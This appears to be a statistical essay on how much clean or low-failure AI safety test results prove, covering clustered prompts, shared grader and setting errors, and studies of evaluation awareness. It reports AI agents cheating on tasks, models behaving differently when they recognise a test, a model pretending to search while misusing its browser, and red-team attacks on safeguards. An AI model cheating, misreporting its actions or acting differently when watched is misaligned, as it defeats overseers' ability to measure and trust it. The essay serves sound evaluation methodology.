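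The most recent results, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, cover questions resolved between January and May 2026. Some of the questions that only bots answered had reduced weights. Without the weights, the top ten bots were the same, except that two swapped places. The 99 questions that the professionals also answered all had a weight of 1.

On those 99 questions, the bot team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. Correlation between the questions would widen this interval, so there would still be no clear difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind, with an interval from 11.4 to 28.6. Only a further design effect of more than 5 would extend that interval to zero, so correlation between questions can't easily explain the professionals' earlier lead.

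Metaculus also compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did. The bot with more reasoning won in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 256 if the comparisons were independent. Metaculus notes that they aren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. If longer reasoning happened to score better on a few of those questions, they could have decided several pairs.

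These comparisons all concern accuracy, not calibration. No weighting of questions can account for an event that affects the whole period. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from its own benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in every one, but resampling questions from one period can't show whether the ranking would hold in another.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. Both the forecast date and the outcome date must differ between periods, so that an event such as the 2024 election is uncertain in only one period. Each period then provides one group of related outcomes, like bank defaults in a single year or results in a single election.

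AI forecasters rarely last long enough to be observed repeatedly. Metaculus has compared bots with professionals in five seasons, but the bots changed from one season to the next, so these are not five observations of the same forecaster. Testing a model on past events is quicker, but the events must be later than its training data. Paleka and colleagues found that the period these events can come from is shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after the training data ends.

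## What does a clean safety test show when prompts share a failure mode?

A safety test may end without a single failure. The standard errors are then zero and resampling can't widen the interval, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. An analyst can work out how high that rate could be before a clean result would be surprising. This limit depends heavily on whether the prompts could have failed separately.

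### The rule of three

If a model fails each prompt with probability p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a clean run of n prompts gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A clean run of 100 prompts gives a bound of about 3%, and a clean run of 1,000 gives about 0.3%. At any true rate above the bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

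Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful answers. A clean run on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean run on it gives an upper bound of 0.14%.

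A safety test can show no failures even when the true failure rate is unacceptable, which is called a false certification. A failure rate of 0.1% would produce about a thousand failures in a million similar requests, but a test with 520 prompts would show none 59.4% of the time. The table gives Kaur's figures for independent prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean run, 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring this chance below 5% |
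|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

A failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many prompts to find. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. If a model causes a harm less than about once in 72,000 prompts, another model with half that failure rate is less than twice as likely to pass all 100,000, so a clean run hardly helps to tell the two apart. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms this rare. OpenAI already combines fixed tests with adversarial auditing and with monitoring during training and deployment, as it explains in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

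### Why clustering makes clean results more common

Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, each family built from one template, and the model's true failure rate is 1%. On average, 5.2 prompts fail per test, whether or not the failures cluster. If prompts fail independently, the failures are spread over about five families, and nearly every test contains at least one failure. If whole families fail together, about one family fails in every two tests, so most tests contain no failures.

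The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Prompts in the same family then fail independently at that family's rate. The chance that all m prompts in a family pass is a product of m factors:

P(no failures) = (1 − p) · (1 − p(1 − ρ)/1) · (1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) · … · (1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 + (m − 2)ρ)).

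Each factor is the chance that the next prompt passes, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise because every pass makes it more likely that the family has a low failure rate. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, the chance of failure after only passes is 1% for the first prompt, 0.5% for the second, 0.33% for the third, and 0.1% for the tenth. Multiplying the ten chances of passing gives a 97.1% chance that a family is clean, so the chance that all 52 families are clean is 0.971⁵², or about 22%. A test with the same number of independent prompts would come out clean only 0.5% of the time.

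The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test falls to 5%. The last two columns of the table show the results if the analyst instead divides 520 by the design effect, 1 + 9ρ, and uses this effective sample size in the formula for independent prompts.

| ρ | Chance of a clean test at a 1% failure rate | Upper bound after a clean test | Chance, using effective sample size | Bound, using effective sample size |
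|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.82% | 6.4% | 1.09% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 1.07% | 15% | 1.60% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 2.0% | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 59% | 5.6% | 59% | 5.6% |

At ρ = 1, the 520 prompts provide only as much information as 52 independent ones, so a 1% failure rate is about as hard to detect as a 0.1% rate would be with 520 independent prompts.

### Why the effective sample size gives a different answer

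The chance of a clean test depends on how many families contain any failure, whereas the effective sample size is meant for the variance of an average. Take ρ = 0.5. If a prompt fails, each of the nine others in its family also fails about half the time, so the average failure belongs to a family with about 5.5 failures. This number is the design effect. Using the effective sample size amounts to assuming that failures always come in groups of 5.5. The expected 5.2 failures would then form about 0.95 groups per test, and the chance of no groups would be e^(−0.95), or 39%.

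But averaging over failures counts a family with ten failures ten times and a family with one failure only once. The average failing family has only about 3.5 failures. The 5.2 failures therefore come from about 1.5 failing families per test, and the chance that a test has no failures is e^(−1.5), or 22%.

The shortcut is conservative because its bounds are too high. Kaur also advises against it because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials. She recommends the beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlation within clusters. But generalized estimating equations don't work for a clean test, because without any failures there is no variation from which to estimate a standard error.

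The beta-binomial model also has a weakness, because the failure rate and ρ don't fully determine the chance of a clean test. If 2% of templates fail about half the time and the rest never fail, the failure rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.5, but the test is clean 35% of the time instead of the 22% given by the beta distribution. If one template in 200 always fails and the others fail 0.5% of the time, the failure rate and ρ are the same again, but the test is clean only 5.7% of the time. When each template has its own failure rate, 35% and 5.7% are the highest and lowest possible chances of a clean test for this overall failure rate and ρ. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test is 2.9% in the first case and 1.0% in the second, compared with 2.0% for the beta distribution.

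An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about ρ or the distribution can count each family once. With one prompt from each of 52 independent families, the chance of a clean test at failure rate p is (1 − p)⁵². Adding the other 468 prompts can't raise that chance, so the bound of 5.6% holds however the prompts within a family depend on each other. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound, 3/52, or 5.8%.

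### How many prompts would be enough?

The sample sizes in the first table are too small when prompts are clustered. The next table gives the number of prompts, in families of ten, needed to bring the chance of a false certification below 5% under the beta-binomial model.

| True failure rate | Independent prompts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 430 | 1,030 | 2,990 |
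| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,290 | 10,230 | 29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,830 | 102,280 | 299,560 |

Here too, adding new templates helps much more than adding variants of old ones. At a 1% failure rate and ρ = 0.5, writing 100 variants of each of the 52 templates instead of ten would raise the total to 5,200 prompts, and the test would still come out clean 6.7% of the time. Doubling the number of templates, with ten variants each, would take 1,040 prompts and lower the chance of a clean result to 4.7%.

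A clean test can't provide an estimate of ρ, so the analyst has to take one from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the model that failed on the same prompts. Values between 0.1 and 0.5 seem a reasonable starting range. Llewellyn and colleagues' experiments with Garak's attack prompts implied correlations of that size, though between repeated answers to the same prompt rather than between variants of a template. If the earlier model failed often, its ρ may be too high for a model that rarely fails, since in the one-factor model the outcome correlation falls as failures become rarer. But if one template contains a trick that nearly always works, ρ can stay high even when failures are very rare.

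Some public benchmarks seem repetitive. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within a benchmark and about 0.06 between prompts and real questions. That gives analysts a reason to check whether outcomes are correlated.

A clean test also bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of request it includes, and benchmark prompts have low similarity to real questions. Kaur notes that ordinary conversations are only one part of what a model receives, so benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than ordinary use.

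### What developers have published

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 includes a precise figure that does not account for correlation between prompts. According to Kaur, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the 328 prompts Anthropic tested. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce such responses is 0.33% to 3.09%.

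But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Kaur points out that the rate of harmful responses is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses, not prompts. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The correlation between responses to the same prompt would be about zero with 4 harmful responses and 1 with 20. According to the card, about half the responses were affected in one of the four cases, so the true number is probably in between. If the 328 prompts also came in families, the interval for prompts would be too narrow as well.

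In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine such disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm included the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported how outcomes depended on one another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well monitors can detect what the model is doing, both in aggregate and for each environment. Such a breakdown is useful for estimating ρ if it includes the number of failures and runs in each environment.

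### A cheating rate of 0.8%

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, publishes safety results for dozens of models. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's main score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%.

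An agent that cheats at an average rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could be cheating 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. In the first case, the choice of scenario makes no difference, and more runs of the same scenarios would make the estimate more precise. In the second case, ρ is about 0.19, and the standard error calculated from the differences between scenarios is 0.8 percentage points, which is as large as the rate itself and would hardly shrink with more runs.

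The two cases also call for different responses. A developer who knows that all the cheating happens in one scenario can investigate what triggers it. A company that uses the agent for similar work would want to know that its own risk may be 20% instead of 0.8%.

A small number of scenarios also limits what the benchmark can show about new ones. If the agent cheated in one of 25 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat is about 18%. If it had cheated in none of them, the bound would still be 11%.

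*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios set in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If scenarios in the same environment share a weakness, the environments are the clusters, and a perfect score in all 11 would put an upper bound of 24% on the average cheating rate in new environments.

Faisal also reports that Gray Swan publishes its full data by model and by environment. Readers can tell from this data whether an agent's cheating is concentrated in one environment, but not always whether it is concentrated in one scenario. In an environment with two scenarios and an average cheating rate of 10%, the agent may cheat 10% of the time in both, or 20% in one and never in the other. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but it could publish anonymous results for each scenario without revealing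 the items.

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval about that wide. The ranking of models with similar rates is therefore uncertain. All the models face the same scenarios, so results for each scenario would allow a paired comparison, which could settle some of these close cases.

### What a report should contain

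Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a test that found no failures. Most of the fields require no new experiments. For correlated prompts, the essential ones are the trial unit, ρ and an upper bound adjusted for clustering. The template should also have a field for the number of clusters, because the bound that needs no assumption about ρ depends on that number.

The table shows how a developer might report the example with 520 prompts.

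| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One answer to one prompt |
| Trials and failures | 520 and 0 |
| Answers per prompt | 1 |
| Clusters | 52 templates with 10 prompts each, grouped before the test |
| ρ | 0.1 to 0.5, estimated from earlier models |
| Upper bound for independent prompts | 0.57% |
| Upper bound adjusted for clustering | 0.82% to 2.0% (beta-binomial model) |
| Upper bound with each template counted once | 5.6% |
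| Scope | New templates of the same kind |

The developer also has to use the same trial unit throughout. Kaur's template computes the effective sample size as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of answers per prompt. This formula is correct only if n counts answers. If n were instead the 328 prompts of the Claude 2 test, the formula would give 66 for m = 5 and ρ = 1. The correct figure is 328 if the prompts are independent, because five identical answers to a prompt count as one trial.

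The choice of unit matters even more when testers adapt their attacks as they go. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial instead of a hundred. A second trial would need a different person or a fresh start, with nothing carried over from the first.

In Gray Swan's public red-teaming, people compete to break models' safeguards. One summary lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. Five participants chosen at random would make more than 6,000 attempts between them on average, but about 22% of such groups would have no successes. If attempts were independent, 6,000 of them would almost certainly include a success. Part of the gap is probably because many participants make only a few attempts, and experts hired for a safety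 test would no doubt try harder. But a report that listed only the number of attempts would make the test look far more thorough than it was.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

Even when prompts are clustered, a clean test is strong evidence against failures that would be common if the model had the weakness in question. Kaur uses 8% as the failure rate for a frequent kind of harm. At that rate, even if all ten prompts in a family always fail together, the 52 families would all pass only 1.3% of the time. If the correlation ρ were 0.5 or less, a clean result would be even rarer. An analyst can therefore rule out a rate of 8% without knowing ρ, as long as the families are independent.

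For a failure rate near 1%, the strength of the evidence depends on ρ. One way to measure that strength is to compare the probability of a clean result under two possible failure rates. The table gives this comparison for the 520 prompts at rates of 0.5% and 1%.

| ρ | How many times as probable a clean test is at 0.5% as at 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, a clean result with independent prompts would make the lower one nearly 14 times as likely as the higher one. With ρ = 0.5, it would make it only about twice as likely. The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely and considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need a clean result that makes the lower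 rate 100 times as likely as the higher one, which takes 915 independent prompts.

Kaur also calculates that, with the same two rates and independent prompts, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five of the 520 prompts, so a single failure also points to the lower rate and isn't a warning sign here. A clean result outweighs a single failure that points to the higher rate only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the higher rate is below 0.13%, the single failure is stronger evidence.

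Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more data than showing that a model's failure rate is low. In Kaur's simulations, a test with 520 independent prompts per model would detect a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

A clean result means more if the same test has caught a model that has the weakness. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and recommends measuring how often the test catches it. Suppose a team of testers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it instead broke 85% of acceptable models, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a test is informative.

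Testers sometimes get a positive control by accident. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes a benchmark of requests related to evading biological screening in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate safety filters turned off, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and received an updated variant, which refused every request.

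The benchmark detected the weakness in the early variant, so the clean result is good evidence that OpenAI fixed it for this task. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks. One update took the model from rarely refusing the requests to refusing them all, which suggests that they share a failure mode. For a claim about biological misuse in general, they are therefore closer to one cluster than to many independent trials, and counting them as one cluster gives an upper bound of 95%. OpenAI also made the update after learning about this weakness, so related requests outside the benchmark would be a better test of whether the fix extends beyond it.

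## What if one error affects every item in the test?

Clustered standard errors and cluster resampling both measure how much results differ between clusters. Neither can detect an error that moves every cluster by the same amount, because it leaves those differences unchanged. Such an error makes the whole test a single cluster, and it can arise when a grader is too strict, a wrong setting makes every task harder than intended, the analyst fits the wrong curve, or the model recognises the test and behaves differently throughout.

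### Why more items don't help

Suppose 100 of 2,000 items fail, or 5%. If the items are independent, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/2,000), or 0.49 percentage points. Now suppose that the test conditions also shift the failure rate by some amount that is the same for all items. Over all the conditions that the evaluator might have used, this shift averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 points. The two variances add, so the total standard error is

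√(0.49² + 2²) ≈ 2.06 points.

| Items | Standard error without the shared error | Total standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.54 points | 2.52 points | 75 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 points | 2.06 points | 112 |
| 20,000 | 0.15 points | 2.01 points | 118 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.00 points | 119 |

The limit of 119 is again 1/ρ, although ρ is only about 0.008 here. A forecaster who predicted a failure rate of 3% would expect 60 failures. For the 100 that occurred, the ordinary test gives a z of 5.2, but including the shared error reduces z to 0.98.

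Resampling the items would give 0.49 points again, because every resample comes from the same shifted results. The 2-point figure has to come from evidence outside the test.

### Faulty graders and wrong settings

A grader can report failures that never happened. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a small share as sabotage. The researchers read some of the flagged transcripts, and all of these were false alarms, usually because the tested model had given reasonable grounds for a suboptimal choice. With enough transcripts, an interval around the flagged rate would have excluded zero, even though they had confirmed no sabotage.

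A wrong setting can also have the opposite effect and hide an ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions a test of hacking ability that someone had accidentally misconfigured, so that no model could solve it. Every honest attempt at such a task fails, so the score is zero with a standard error of zero, which looks like a precise measurement of a weak model. Running a known solution through the test first would expose this kind of mistake.

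### METR's curve-fitting mistake

Errors in the analysis also affect every item. METR reported in a March 2026 note that its procedure for fitting time-horizon curves had penalized the square of the steepness β, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty on 3 March reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A small change in steepness matters because the suite has few long tasks, so a strong model's horizon depends on how the curve continues beyond most of the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve then falls to 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, but at 10 hours if β is 0.86.

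The published intervals could not have revealed this mistake, because METR's bootstrap refits the curve to each resample and every refit included the same penalty. The intervals were generally wide enough to contain the corrected values, since they often extend a factor of two in each direction and a 20% cut is a factor of only 1.25. But they were that wide because there were few tasks. With ten times as many task families, an interval that extended a factor of two would extend a factor of about 1.25, and the corrected value would lie at its edge. With still more families, the interval would exclude it.

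Comparing models would not have cancelled the error either, because the penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. This exaggerated the progress between them.

After the correction, METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. In one check, METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit a few failures on easy tasks. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

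*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside critique, argues that METR's published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because METR's curve ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. But METR's own alternative fits mostly lengthened recent models' 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the critique's horizon covers both hard and easy tasks of a given length, while METR's describes a task of typical difficulty. A bootstrap that keeps the same type of curve throughout would not reveal either discrepancy.

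### Prompts that mention an evaluation

A model can cause a shared error if it behaves differently in tests. For *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) wrote 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, each in two wordings. They introduced each request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, for a total of 840 answers per model. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, graded the answers without seeing the introductions.

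The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the results were with the evaluation introduction than with the live one. The OLMo-3 base model has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Change in refusals | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| OLMo-3 base | −10.7 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −15.0 | +12.1 |
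| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | 0.0 |

Only OLMo-3-Instruct was more cautious in what looked like a test. Its 4.3-point increase in refusals could easily be chance, but it refused 11.8 points more often than with the standalone introduction (p = 0.007). The others refused less in the apparent test, so a safety benchmark that was recognizable as a test would make them look worse than they are in use. Because the direction of the effect differs between models, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score.

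With 20 items, some of these results are fragile. Burnat and Davidson tested whether OLMo's extra training had changed the effect of the evaluation introduction on harmful answers. A regression with standard errors clustered by item gave a p-value of 0.025. When they resampled the 20 items 1,000 times, refitted the regression each time and compared the original test statistic with the resampled ones, the p-value was 0.18.

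They kept the p-value of 0.025 as their main result, arguing that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples and that the p-value rose to 0.18 because a few resamples contained almost no harmful answers, which made the standard errors unstable. That explains the rise but doesn't make 0.025 reliable, because clustered standard errors need more than 20 clusters when the outcome is rare. A single item produced 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful answers, and any given item is missing from about 36% of resamples, so the result is best treated as tentative. The corresponding p-value for refusals hardly changed, from 0.050 to 0.062.

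The study also used only one wording to announce an evaluation, and it mentioned safety. The models may have reacted to the word "safety" rather than to the idea of a test. Burnat and Davidson recommend varying the wording in future studies.

### How often models recognise tests

Models often say they might be in a test even when the prompt doesn't mention one. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

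These rates are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The rates are much higher when researchers ask directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. The model labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a more varied mix. Given one test transcript and one real one, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

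An analyst can compare a model's behaviour on items it recognised as tests with its behaviour on the rest, but not if it recognised every item. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on many variants of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail. The model mentioned a test in some variants of all three, so Anthropic expected that it had silently recognised the other variants too. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withholding the full results, in a passage of its report quoted by Willison (2025).

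Recognising a test matters only if it changes an agent's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A wrong guess about a test's purpose may therefore do more harm than recognising the test.

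Anthropic's newest models may react more strongly than earlier ones to the mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The findings come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

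Anthropic's own figures also suggest that awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. Another LessWrong author, cheema (2026), discusses them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures come from the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the report hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An analyst would need those estimates to include the shared error in an interval.

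### Repeating the test under other conditions

Repeating a test can reveal a shared error only if the repeat changes what caused the error. For example, the same grader will mostly repeat its mistakes if it rates every answer again, but a different grader may not make them.

Burnat and Davidson regraded all their answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content. OLMo-3-Instruct still gave the fewest harmful answers in the apparent evaluation, but most of the differences between models were no longer significant, partly because the two graders measured different things. Llama Guard marked some refusals as unsafe because they named the dangerous topic, while Qwen marked some general explanations as harmful although they contained no real instructions. Llama Guard also marked 45% of the empty answers as unsafe until Burnat and Davidson overrode those results. Averaging the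 two graders' scores would mix two different measures, so someone has to decide what the test should measure and check both graders against human labels.

Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real traffic. Souly and colleagues built a realistic imitation of a coding tool, and on ordinary tasks the models could hardly distinguish it from real use. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might be equally suspicious of such a task in real use, in which case the test would still represent its behaviour there.

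If an evaluator runs the test under several conditions, she can treat the conditions as a further level of sampling. Suppose she divides n items evenly among K independently chosen combinations of grader, settings and team, and the shared error has standard deviation τ. The variance of the overall failure rate is then approximately

Var = p(1 − p)/n + τ²/K.

With 2,000 items in total and a τ of 2 points, the standard error falls from 2.06 points under one condition to 1.11 under four and 0.80 under ten. Four conditions with 500 items each therefore give a much smaller standard error than one condition with 20,000 items, which gives 2.01. She can estimate τ from the differences between conditions, or add the conditions as a new top level in a hierarchical bootstrap like METR's. But with only two or three conditions, both methods are as unreliable as they are with two or three clusters.

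Li and colleagues show how much an overlooked condition can matter, in this case which model wrote the conversation being judged. They asked six models to judge real conversations produced by the same six models, with about 50 judgments for each pairing, or 1,800 in all. The identity of the writing model explained 11.25% of the variance in the judgments. If we treat that share as an intraclass correlation, the 1,800 judgments carry only about as much information as 52 independent ones for a claim about conversations with other models. Having a new model rewrite up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect.

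The formula also assumes that the conditions' errors are independent, but teams often use the same testing software and the same language model as a grader for every condition. If half the variance of the shared error is common to all four conditions, the standard error is 1.65 points instead of 1.11, and adding conditions can't bring it below 1.41.

### Widening the interval by past errors

When a test can't be repeated, the analyst can estimate the size of the shared error from earlier tests, as election forecasters do with past polling errors. This requires a record of predictions and outcomes. Williams and colleagues have started such a record for OpenAI's models. They predicted how often a new model would misbehave in 20 ways, then measured the actual rates after release. Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

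Suppose such a test finds 30 cases of some misbehaviour in 300,000 conversations, or 10 per 100,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 7 to 14. If past predictions were typically off by a factor of two, the analyst adds (ln 2)² to the variance of the logarithm of the rate, which widens the interval to about 2.5 to 41.

In their worst error, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or 21 times as high. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. If the two had matched exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

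Some errors also don't show up in the record. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that counts too many replies as misbehaviour inflates both the prediction and the outcome. A short record is also imprecise. If the 2 points in the first example came from only four past tests, a t distribution would widen the 95% interval from about ±4 points to ±5.7.

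One objection is that past errors may not predict new ones. Developers fix the mistakes they find, as METR did with its penalty and OpenAI with part of its test environment, and new models bring new problems. Based on peralice's result for the earlier version of Fable, an analyst would have expected a line about testing to change the cheating rate by 4 points, but it changed the rate by 27 points for Fable 5.2.

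But leaving the term out amounts to guessing that the shared error is zero, which the record already contradicts. In the example with 2,000 items, suppose the true τ is 2 points. A nominal 95% interval that leaves out τ contains the true failure rate only about 36% of the time. If the analyst guesses 1 point, half the correct value, coverage rises to 71%. If she guesses 4 points, coverage is almost 100%, but the interval extends 8 points to either side of a 5% failure rate and so includes zero.
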